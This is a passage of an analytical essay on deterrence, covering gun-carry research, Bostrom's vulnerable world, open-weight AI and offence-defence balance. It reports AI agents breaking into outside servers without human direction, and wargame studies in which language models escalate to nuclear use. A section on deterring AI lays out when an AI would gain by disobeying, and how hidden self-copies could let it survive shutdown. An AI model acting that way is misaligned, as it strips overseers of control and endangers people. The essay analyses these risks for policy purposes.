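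Synthetic control also depends on which states go into the blends. By the 2000s, few states were left without a right-to-carry law, and New York was one of them. If crime fell in New York because of better policing, any blend that included it would make the adopting states look worse. Crack caused the same problem for Lott and Mustard, except that here the bias would count against the laws. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, a review of such studies, describes a published comment that reanalyzed the 33 states and found that violent crime had gone down more often than up. In another study the review covers, homicide rose in only one of eight states.

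### Where the evidence stands now

RAND has reviewed this research for ten years, and its assessment of shall-issue laws has become steadily less favourable. *Effects of Concealed-Carry Laws on Violent Crime* (2020) rated the evidence that these laws may increase violent crime as "limited", which can mean one sound study that no equally good study contradicts. It rated the evidence on homicide as "inconclusive". *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) gave RAND's highest rating, "supportive", to the finding that shall-issue laws increase firearm violence.

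The fifth and last scheduled edition, which RAND (2026) published in January, draws on 207 studies of 18 kinds of policy. According to *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026), the edition gives its highest rating to the evidence that shall-issue laws increase total homicides, firearm homicides and violent crime.

A blog post, *On RAND's Recent Report* (2023), objected that only three of the twelve studies behind the 2023 homicide rating had found a statistically significant increase. However, the other nine did not show that the laws had no effect. Rosanna Smart, who helps lead the project, told Governing that the top rating means a relatively large number of studies have produced consistent, precise findings. Readers who count all twelve studies equally, whatever their methods, will find the evidence weaker than RAND did.

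In *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, Williams complains on behalf of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, that the philanthropy Arnold Ventures pays for the work. RAND discloses this funding. The funding is a reason to check RAND's methods carefully, but not evidence that its conclusions are wrong.

The next change in the law will be harder to study. The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that states cannot make applicants prove a special need to carry a gun, which removed the may-issue states researchers had used for comparison. Many states have also stopped requiring a permit at all. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public*, most earlier studies treated permitless carry and shall-issue laws as a single policy, so they are of limited help in judging the effect of dropping the permit. *Examining the Impact of Permitless Firearm Legislation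 and COVID-19 on Crime* looked at permitless carry separately and found no significant change in homicide, assault or robbery in Lexington, Oklahoma City or Tulsa. Three cities provide little evidence, however. The estimate for homicides in Lexington was a 12% increase, but the data were compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 66% rise.

The claim that right-to-carry laws reduce violent crime now has little support. They more likely increase it somewhat, though the size of the effect is uncertain. But even a perfect study of these laws would compare an American state with many guns to a similar state where more people carry them in public. It could not show what would happen if a disarmed country armed itself, or if an armed one gave up its guns. The philosopher Jeff McMahan similarly argued on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics that the statistics gun-rights supporters cite show, at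 most, what happens when cooperative people give up their guns and determined criminals keep theirs.

### A right that does not depend on the average

The libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer thinks people may have a right to own guns even if guns do more harm than good. In an example from *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?* (Huemer, 2003), a killer breaks into a house and an accomplice holds the victim down. The accomplice clearly shares the blame for the death. Huemer argues that the accomplice would be almost as guilty if he had instead taken away the gun the victim kept by the bed, and that a government that bans guns does something similar to people who could otherwise have saved themselves.

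Huemer believes that private guns probably do more good than harm. He also argues that a ban would be unjustified unless the harms were at least several times greater than the benefits. Even if guns saved 1,000 innocent people a year and killed 2,000 others, he would oppose a ban, because the government would be sacrificing some people to protect others.

McMahan and the philosopher Nicholas Dixon objected that people also have a right to be free from gun violence, and that a ban that makes everyone safer does not violate anyone's right to self-defence. Huemer (2019) rejected both points in *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints*. Crummett and Swenson replied to Huemer in *Gun Control, the Right to Self-Defense, and Reasonable Beneficence to All*, but still called the argument from self-defence one of the strongest against gun control.

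The disagreement is about whether a fair policy should reduce the risk each person faces before anyone knows who will need a gun, or avoid disarming the particular people who will later need one. Huemer's argument may well succeed as a defence of gun ownership, but it does not show that an armed society is safer.

### Why a street is not a nuclear standoff

A submarine can retaliate after its country has been destroyed, but a person who has been shot dead can't shoot back, so whoever draws first may face no retaliation. Two air forces with their bombers parked in the open are in much the same position. Concealed guns make the problem worse in one respect, because a frightened person can't tell whether a stranger reaching into his coat has a weapon. Criminals also choose when to attack. A five-year American study, cited by Donohue and his colleagues, found that victims of violent crime used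 or threatened to use a gun in 0.8% of cases.

Many killings also begin as arguments in which neither person calmly weighs the gains against the risks. In 2013, two Michigan drivers with gun permits pulled over after a dispute about tailgating, and each shot the other dead. Both could see the danger, but neither was deterred. People also tend to overestimate their self-control. In a national survey of Americans, half placed themselves in the top 10% for their ability to own a handgun responsibly.

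An attacker who does stop to think may expect to get away with it. A missile launch can usually be traced to a country, but a masked robber can disappear into a large city.

Police can arrest a killer after the victim is dead, so they provide a kind of second strike that the victim cannot. They also protect people who own no weapons. Two nuclear powers have no comparable authority above them. The case for arming citizens is therefore weaker in a well-policed town, especially if the guns make police work harder. It is stronger in a remote valley where help is an hour away, or in a country where the police work for the local gang. A law that makes one of these places safer could make another more dangerous.

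Guns have one great advantage over nuclear weapons in that a society can survive when deterrence fails. The United States has thousands of gun murders a year, and a policy that prevented more killings than it caused would be a success even if deterrence failed every day. A society can also change a gun law after ten years of bad results, whereas a single failure of nuclear deterrence might leave nobody to correct the mistake.

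### Cheap weapons and tyranny

Crime statistics can't be used to test the claim that an armed public keeps a government in check. George Orwell made a version of this claim in *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), where he proposed that despotism tends to flourish when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

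Muskets were simple enough to make almost anywhere, and Orwell thought they had made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were more complicated but cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Bulgarians, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Orwell expected the atomic bomb to have the opposite effect because only three or four countries could afford it. He thought these countries would probably agree tacitly never to use it against each other, and would use it to threaten people who couldn't retaliate. The result would be "a peace that is no peace", with two or three super-states that nobody could conquer from outside or overthrow from within.

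He was right that the nuclear powers would avoid using the bomb on each other, but wrong about how secure it would make them at home. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it had tens of thousands of warheads, but they were little use against crowds in its own cities, and too few soldiers and officials were willing to fight for its rulers. The European empires also broke up after 1945, including those of Britain and France, which had nuclear weapons or would soon get them. Cheap rifles helped some of the rebels, but they have also armed militias and warlords who oppressed the people around them, so a weapon that weakens the state does not necessarily give the public more power.

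Orwell added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". Armoured vehicles and helicopters give a government some answer to rifles, although occupying armies have often found it inadequate. If the atomic bomb had been as cheap as a bicycle or an alarm clock, he thought, it might have ended national sovereignty and the police state, or it might have "plunged us back into barbarism". People who apply his rule to newer technologies such as open-weight AI models can easily forget that he did not claim a cheap weapon is always good for freedom.

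### The weapons Rothbard would not defend

If people have a right to own a pistol, it is not obvious where the right stops. Libertarians disagree about this, as they do about war in general. Mises Daily's *The Justice and Prudence of War* (2006) describes views ranging from Leonard Peikoff's defence of using nuclear weapons against civilian targets to Robert LeFevre's rejection of violence even in self-defence.

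Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted to abolish the state, distinguished most clearly between force used against an attacker and force that harms bystanders. *War, Peace, and the State* (Rothbard, 1963) starts from the rule that nobody may use or threaten violence against a person who has not attacked anyone. If Smith steals from Jones, Jones may use force to stop him, but he may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to catch him. Rothbard wrote that a man who kills bystanders in self-defence is acting on the slogan "Give me liberty or give them death".

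Rothbard argued that an archer or a rifleman can choose to hit only the guilty, but that nobody can do this with a nuclear weapon, or even with ordinary bombs dropped from the air, except in the very rare case of a large area inhabited only by criminals. He therefore condemned threatening to use nuclear weapons as well as using them, and called nuclear disarmament the highest political good of the time. This rules out MAD entirely, since each side keeps the peace by threatening millions of innocent people. Rothbard's rule prohibits such threats even if they save those same people by preventing a war.

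He overstated the difference between the weapons. A nuclear torpedo fired at a warship in mid-ocean might kill only the ship's crew, and a careless man with a rifle can easily hit a bystander. But the distinction is sound for the nuclear weapons that mattered most, which were aimed at cities or were powerful enough to destroy towns near their targets. It also explains how someone can consistently support both private gun ownership and nuclear disarmament.

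Orwell considered what a weapon costs, and Rothbard considered whether its user can aim it only at the guilty. The rifle is acceptable by both standards and the hydrogen bomb by neither. A weapon as cheap as an alarm clock that killed everyone nearby would, at least at first, give the weak some power against the strong, but it would also put every bystander at the mercy of anyone who bought one.

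## Where does deterrence fail as destructive power spreads?

Nuclear deterrence has only ever had to work on a handful of governments, and governments are unusually easy to threaten. For the prospect of retaliation to hold someone back, that person, group or state needs

- something to lose that matters more to them than what they would gain,
- an address to which the victim can send the retaliation,
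- an understanding of the threat and of what would trigger it, and
- control over their own weapons, so that no attack happens unless they choose it.

The Soviet leaders met these conditions fairly well. They had cities and a state they wanted to keep, everyone knew where they were, and they followed American statements closely. Their weak point was control over their weapons. In 1962, a Soviet submarine carried a nuclear torpedo while out of contact with Moscow. It is much harder to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, or a group that nobody can find. A million owners of a weapon are far more likely than nine to include such people or groups.

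### Nine holders and a million

Suppose that each holder of a weapon has a small chance *p* of using it in a given year, and so a chance of 1 − *p* of not using it. If there are *N* holders and they act independently, the chance that none of them uses it is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one of them does is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The table sets *p* at one in a million.

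| Holders | Chance of at least one use in a year | Chance of at least one use in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0009% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 55% |
| 100,000 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Practically certain |

A one-in-a-million yearly chance that any one holder uses the weapon is optimistic. Even if the yearly risk of nuclear war is only 0.1%, that comes to about one in 9,000 for each of the nine nuclear states. For a million holders to pose the same total risk as those nine, each would have to be about 110,000 times less likely than a nuclear state to use the weapon.

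Threats of retaliation may do little to lower the average chance that a holder uses the weapon, because a few very dangerous people can account for most of it. Suppose that 999,900 of the million holders would never use the weapon, and that each of the other hundred has a 1% chance of using it every year. The average is still one in a million, and the chance of at least one attack in a year is still 63%. If those hundred people don't care what happens to them, threats of retaliation won't deter the only holders who might attack. A background check that kept the weapon from ninety of the hundred would cut the annual risk to about 10%.

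Holders would not act independently, since the same war or ideology may provoke many of them at once. Suppose attacks average one a year. If they were independent, the chance of at least one in a randomly chosen year would be 63%. If they all fell in one year out of ten, that chance would drop to 10%, but the bad year would bring about ten attacks. Such clustering would probably delay the first attack, which helps if a single attack would end civilisation, but it would not reduce the expected number of cities lost if each attack destroys one. If each attack, including copycat attacks, inspires half an attack on average, the expected total doubles.

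The formula also leaves out defence. If defenders stopped 99% of attempts, a million holders would produce a successful attack only about once a century. People who argue that everyone should have powerful AI to protect themselves are hoping for roughly this outcome.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, someone could make one with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

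In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they shouldn't publish. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason. It could then have confiscated glass and batteries. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and give up electricity, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials.

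Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition describes a world like ours, where states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have widely varied motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of humanity or more than halving the world economy for over a decade.

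The number of holders at which deterrence fails depends on how much damage each can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a germ that killed billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably last only a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

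His "safe first strike" scenario needs only two nuclear powers, and neither has to be fanatical. He imagines a history in which the superpowers could easily track each other's submarines, one nuclear explosion could destroy other nuclear weapons over a much wider area, and launches were very hard to detect. Neither side could then have counted on retaliating, and ordinary fear might have been enough to start a war. The two cases need different remedies. Keeping nuclear weapons away from the public would not calm two frightened superpowers. Submarines that nobody can find could reassure them, but would not stop a cult.

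Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Hanson (2018) was more sceptical. In the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worried that planning around extreme and very unlikely scenarios may lead to poor policy ("bad cases make bad law").

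The missing data are a fair objection to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable. They are a weaker objection to Bostrom's hypothesis, because a cheap way to build a bomb would not appear in any statistics until somebody found it. For the same reason, even centuries of safety could not refute the hypothesis, so it doesn't alone tell us how much protection is justified.

He argues that the world would need ubiquitous, real-time surveillance to handle any invention of this kind, in some cases before anyone made the invention. A government that could detect a bomb in any home could also find every dissident. Orwell feared super-states that nobody could overthrow from within, and surveillance on this scale would help to create one. A single world authority would leave only one holder of this destructive power, but that holder could still be dangerous. If it had a 0.5% chance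 each year of becoming a tyranny that nobody could remove, the chance over a century would be 39%, and there would be no rival left to deter it.

Bostrom says these considerations don't settle whether more surveillance or a world government would be desirable. He also suggests narrower measures against biological attacks, such as background checks on staff in some laboratories and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. Like the background check that stops ninety dangerous people out of a hundred, these measures could remove much of the risk without requiring surveillance of everyone, but they work only against dangers that somebody has foreseen.

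### Retaliating against the right party

Deterrence by punishment also gets weaker if the victim can't tell who attacked. Suppose nine governments have a weapon and one of them uses it secretly. Investigators find a clue that is sure to fit the culprit and has a 1% chance of fitting each innocent government. The clue has a 92% chance of fitting only the culprit. If a million people had the weapon, the same clue would also fit about 10,000 innocent people. An attacker might also plant a false clue to set two enemies against each other.

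A company or state may not know that its own AI has attacked someone. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, disclosed a break-in. OpenAI says it took several more days to establish that its own *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, were probably responsible. Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face, so a threat to retaliate could not have dissuaded anyone. The prospect of fines or lawsuits might still make a company more careful beforehand. But few people would believe a state that threatened to destroy cities over another state's carelessness.

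Two months later, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert wrote in *US v China*, an opinion piece in The Straits Times (2026), that this raised, for the first time, the prospect of AI systems causing hostile acts without any political decision. Schelling and others had worried about accidental war decades earlier, but the older accidents mostly involved a government's own forces, whereas a private company's agent could now cause one. A stray agent in an ally's computers is embarrassing, but one in China's nuclear command network might look like the first move of a war, and Washington could find it hard to prove that nobody had sent it.

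Governments don't always watch their own systems closely either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. But officials who don't know whether anyone will monitor a system can hardly promise a rival that it will stay under control.

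### How close was the near miss over a Chinese ship?

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN broke the story of an incident during the spring 2026 war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Ten days later, in September, The Intercept published Sam Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, which took the story from CNN.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* summarises CNN's account. An American special operations analyst gave a chatbot details of a Chinese ship's cargo, along with secret intercepts and public information. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this into an intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Troops were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials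 rechecked the intelligence and found the mistake.

Four people familiar with the episode spoke to CNN anonymously. Two of them said that armed troops were preparing to board, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*. The ship's name and the exact date are not public, and CNN could not find out what the cargo really was or which chatbot the analyst had used. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. It did not answer CNN, and later told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports. Many other outlets have repeated the story, but they relied on CNN and did not confirm it independently.

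It is fairly credible that a false AI-assisted report set off preparations to intercept a ship. The evidence that this nearly caused a war is much weaker, because it is one source's remark that the report "almost started a war". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* changed "a war" to World War III, and Biddle wrote that the incident could have led to human extinction. Extinction would have required the troops to board, China to respond with force, and both countries to let the fighting become nuclear, but the reporting covers only the preparations for boarding.

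Even on a cautious reading, the incident is a bad sign for deterrence. A threat restrains people by letting them avoid harm if they behave, but a state can't protect itself by good behaviour if its rival acts on a false report. Somebody prevented the boarding by checking the original information, as American officers checked theirs during the false alarm of 1979. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI is putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, which leaves less time for checking.

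### Language models in simulated crises

In the case of the ship, the mistake came from a chatbot, but people decided how to respond. Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how AI might behave if it made or shaped such decisions.

The early study *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) had language models play invented nations in wargames. Most of the models escalated, and some entered arms races that in rare cases led to the deployment of nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Companies have since replaced those models several times, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

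Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used three much more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

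| Share of each model's games in which it | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. When both sides believed each other's threats, conflict sped up, the opposite of what a deterrence strategist would hope for. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

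GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline, in all of those games compared with 17% of its open-ended ones. In one game with a deadline, it announced a large escalation on turn 18 but did very little. On turn 19, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of bluffing and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the two.

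Models chose to use nuclear weapons much less often in a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions about what a country should do. In the questions about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did. The models recommended threatening to use them far more often, between 8% and 22% of the time depending on the model.

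Part of the difference comes from how the two studies count. Payne counted whether a model used nuclear weapons at any point in a game, and his games lasted about sixteen turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would use them at least once in 28% of such games. That is still far below the 64% to 86% he found. The rest of the gap may be due to the different models, or to the different tasks, since his models were trying to beat an opponent over many turns, while those in the larger study gave advice once.

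Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options across runs. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias. Other researchers found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

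These studies are good evidence that a model's advice in a crisis can change for reasons that should not matter, which is a strong reason not to rely on it. They are weaker evidence of how often an AI would start a war, because a model in a wargame may be imitating the strategists and novelists in its training data, or just trying to win. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', and a real leader would have advisers, allies and time to ask for more information. An earlier study compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

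### Could threats deter an AI?

None of these games tested whether a threat could deter an AI system pursuing its own aims. The threats were against an invented country, and the model itself lost nothing when that country suffered losses. The same four conditions are still a guide to where such threats might work.

An AI with aims of its own would have something to lose if it needed to keep running, or needed computers and access to the outside world, to achieve them. Suppose it values achieving its aims in full at 100, what it could achieve while obeying its operators at 20, and being shut down at 0. If the operators will shut it down when they catch it disobeying, it does better by disobeying when its chance of getting away with it is above 20%. If they are going to replace it next month anyway, obeying might be worth only 2, and any chance above 2% would be enough.

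An AI's operators could discourage disobedience by catching it more often or by leaving the AI better off if it obeys. Making the threat harsher helps only if the AI considers some outcome worse than being shut down. Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot someone unless they stop must also include a believable promise not to shoot if they do. An AI that expects its operators to replace it whatever it does has no such promise. GPT-5.2's behaviour when it faced defeat at a deadline is consistent with this reasoning, although the model was playing a role.

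An AI may also not run in any one place. If it has copied itself to computers in several countries, its operators can't punish it by switching off one machine, and a copy might accept its own deletion if the others shared its aims and could carry on. Hidden copies would let an AI survive an attack and still respond, as hidden submarines do for a nuclear power.

An AI model would probably understand a threat but might not believe it. Developers often test models in invented situations, so a real threat could look like another test.

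Control is the hardest condition for current AI systems to meet, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Changing what a model usually does is not enough when the model runs very often. If a threat reduced the chance of a dangerous act to one in a million per conversation, and the model had a million conversations a day, the chance of at least one such act each day would still be 63%.

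Developers have options with a model that governments lack with each other. They can run the same test on it thousands of times, retrain it, and limit what it can reach. These measures resemble deterrence by denial, and they don't depend on how the system responds to threats. Deterrence by punishment requires that people can still carry out the punishment after the AI has made its first move, so an off switch would have to survive that move, as a second-strike force must survive a first strike.

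## Would giving everyone powerful AI make the world safer?

OpenAI's founders thought powerful AI would be safer in many hands than in a few. When they announced the organisation in December 2015, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted their wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The sentence now appears on OpenAI's website without "safely" (OpenAI, 2015).

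Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's two co-chairs, argued that most people are good, so together they can contain the occasional Dr Evil, and he expected "many, many AIs" to stop bad actors in the same way, according to *Elon Musk and partners form nonprofit to stop AI from ruining the world* (2015). He also told the journalist Steven Levy that AI should be free to everyone, and not "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human", in an interview quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, an early critique of OpenAI.

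Altman argued that if most people have AI, they can stop the few who misuse it, and nobody can use it to dominate everyone else. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* quotes a remark from the launch that combines these two arguments by saying wide access is the best defence against misuse because it prevents any one person or small group from holding the power alone. But each argument needs its own evidence, since wide access could make terrorism easier even if it makes tyranny harder.

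"Giving everyone AI" could mean letting the public use a model through a company's website, where the company can watch for misuse, refuse requests and ban people. It could also mean publishing an open-weight model, which anyone can run in private after removing the safeguards. OpenAI writes in *Our principles* that it hopes to "put truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", but it doesn't release the weights of its strongest models.

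Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted companies to publish their AI models. In early 2024 he told TIME that the choice was between keeping AI under wraps and opening it up as widely as possible, "so that the bad guys always trail behind". He argued that if someone built a harmful AI, smarter good ones would take it down, as police and armies do. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force. LeCun replied that Americans can buy a gun anywhere, and when asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to them than AI. The comparison doesn't help his case, because the best recent studies suggest that letting more Americans carry guns increases violent crime.

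The investor Marc Andreessen accepted in 2023 that AI would make crime easier. He gave the example of fake content, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen blasts AI moral panic* (2023), and said people could counter it with systems that verify who they are and what is real. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he asked governments and companies to "use AI to maximize society's defensive capabilities". He also wanted the West to achieve global dominance in AI. These aims conflict once Western companies publish their best models, because rival armies can easily download them too.

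Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a narrower proposal in 2023. He called it d/acc, where "acc" is short for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. As Unchained explains it, society should favour technologies that make people harder to attack. Buterin's example was Switzerland, whose mountains made its communities hard to attack and so helped them govern themselves. Unlike mountains, a general-purpose AI model might help attackers as well as defenders.

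### A check on concentrated power

Yann LeCun worries more about who controls AI than about its misuse. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and if a few companies own the assistants, those companies will influence what everyone reads. He thinks we need a variety of assistants for the same reason we need a variety of newspapers.

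A stronger argument than this one about information is that AI could make rulers less dependent on other people. Rulers have always needed others to carry out their orders, as the Soviet leaders found in 1991, but a ruler whose AI systems could read every message, run the ministries and fly the armed drones would need far fewer willing people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes the open release of the most dangerous models, but it also warns that AI surveillance could produce an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Such a regime could last for generations, so even a small chance of it matters a great deal.

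Open-weight models offer some protection against this. Suppose a government orders every AI company in the country to refuse questions about a disputed election. A newspaper that uses a company's website can no longer get answers about it, but one that runs an open-weight model on its own computers still can. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lists related benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can keep their data private, the developer can't change or withdraw the model, and outside researchers can do safety work that requires access to the parameters.

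Buterin has since extended the argument in his essay "Balance of Power", where he wrote that economies of scale now give large governments and companies more of an advantage than the old counterweights can offset. According to *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, his remedies include making the powerful share their technology.

Releasing a model openly does not give everyone the computers to run it, though. If an intelligence agency can run 100,000 copies of a model and each of its critics can run one, the agency still has far more power than they do. The critics may not need equal power, since a single newspaper can expose a fraud. But they would struggle to match the agency at tasks that require many copies, such as watching millions of people.

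There are other ways to limit concentrated power. Several competing companies in different countries could offer similar models, and laws could let outsiders inspect them. OpenAI wants democratic processes, not just AI companies, to settle the key decisions about AI. Under these measures, companies could still block dangerous requests. But a government could pressure all the companies in its territory at once, and laws offer little protection against people who control the courts.

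There is a good case for making capable models widely available, including some that no company can switch off, but that doesn't mean companies should release every capability at once. A newspaper, for example, mostly needs a model that can read documents, check facts and write, and a model a year behind the best at hacking could do this almost as well. The argument for releasing everything is strongest if the danger is that someone will use a lead in hacking or weapons to seize power, because a model that lags in those abilities would do little to stop them. But in that case a public release would also help criminals the most.

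### Why attackers may benefit more

Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They think attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. A new pathogen can multiply and spread while doctors are still working on a treatment, and many known viruses have no cure.

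*Patch lag* is the time between discovering a flaw in a computer system and fixing it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this can last years or decades in infrastructure. An operator may be unable to shut the system down for repairs, the company that wrote the software may have gone out of business, or other equipment may depend on the old version.

An attacker may also need only one flaw, while the defender has to fix them all. Even if the owner of a system with 100 serious flaws has a 99% chance of fixing each one, the chance of fixing all 100 is only 37%. The attacker's advantage is smaller where defences come in layers, since getting past one layer may achieve nothing.

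Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a dual-use technology should spread freely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They dismiss the "hands-off" strategy, which would lift all restrictions on AI models and chips, as neither credible nor coherent. That verdict is broader than their evidence, since they accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can be much more resilient, and most uses of AI have nothing to do with viruses or power stations.

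History is somewhat reassuring. Maxwell Tabarrok argues that attack and defence in computing and biology have both improved enormously over the past century without the balance between them shifting much. According to *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?*, he thinks AI may follow the same pattern. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives the example of accurate long-range rifles, which let an assassin shoot at a president from half a kilometre away. Someone who considered only the rifles would have predicted many more assassinations of presidents, but bodyguards adapted.

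Defenders had decades to adapt to the rifle, however, and adapting was expensive. A president now travels with armoured cars and a large security staff, which few other people can afford. The number of assassinations can therefore stay steady despite a large shift towards attack, if the likely victims spend much more on protection. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* similarly objects to using deaths in conflict as evidence, because they do not measure the balance.

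### When both sides get better tools

A public release gives the same tool to attackers and defenders. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in some kinds of conflict, increasing both sides' efforts together helps attackers at first and defenders later.

Their simplest case is an invasion. Suppose a border has ten crossing points, each with room for only 1,000 soldiers from each side, and every defender can stop two attackers. The defenders don't know where the attack will come, so they spread out evenly. If each country has 1,000 soldiers, there are 100 defenders at each point. The attackers all go to one point, lose 200 and get 800 through. If each country has 2,000 soldiers, the attackers can storm two points and get 1,200 through. But if each country has 5,000, the 500 defenders at each point can stop all 1,000 attackers who fit there,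 so nobody gets through.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share *x* of them. The attacker finds 100*x* flaws. The defender has missed a share 1 − *x* of those, so if it patches everything it finds, the attacker can still use

100*x*(1 − *x*).

Real defenders don't patch everything. If they patch a share *p* of the flaws they find, the number becomes 100*x*(1 − *px*).

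| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | If they patch 90% | If they patch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 17.1 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.8 | 50 |

When defenders patch every flaw they find, better tools make them less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. When they patch only half of what they find, better tools never help them. Even defenders who patch 90% are slightly less safe at the bottom of their column, where the tools are best, than at the top. The hopeful long-run result therefore depends at least as much on patching flaws as on finding them.

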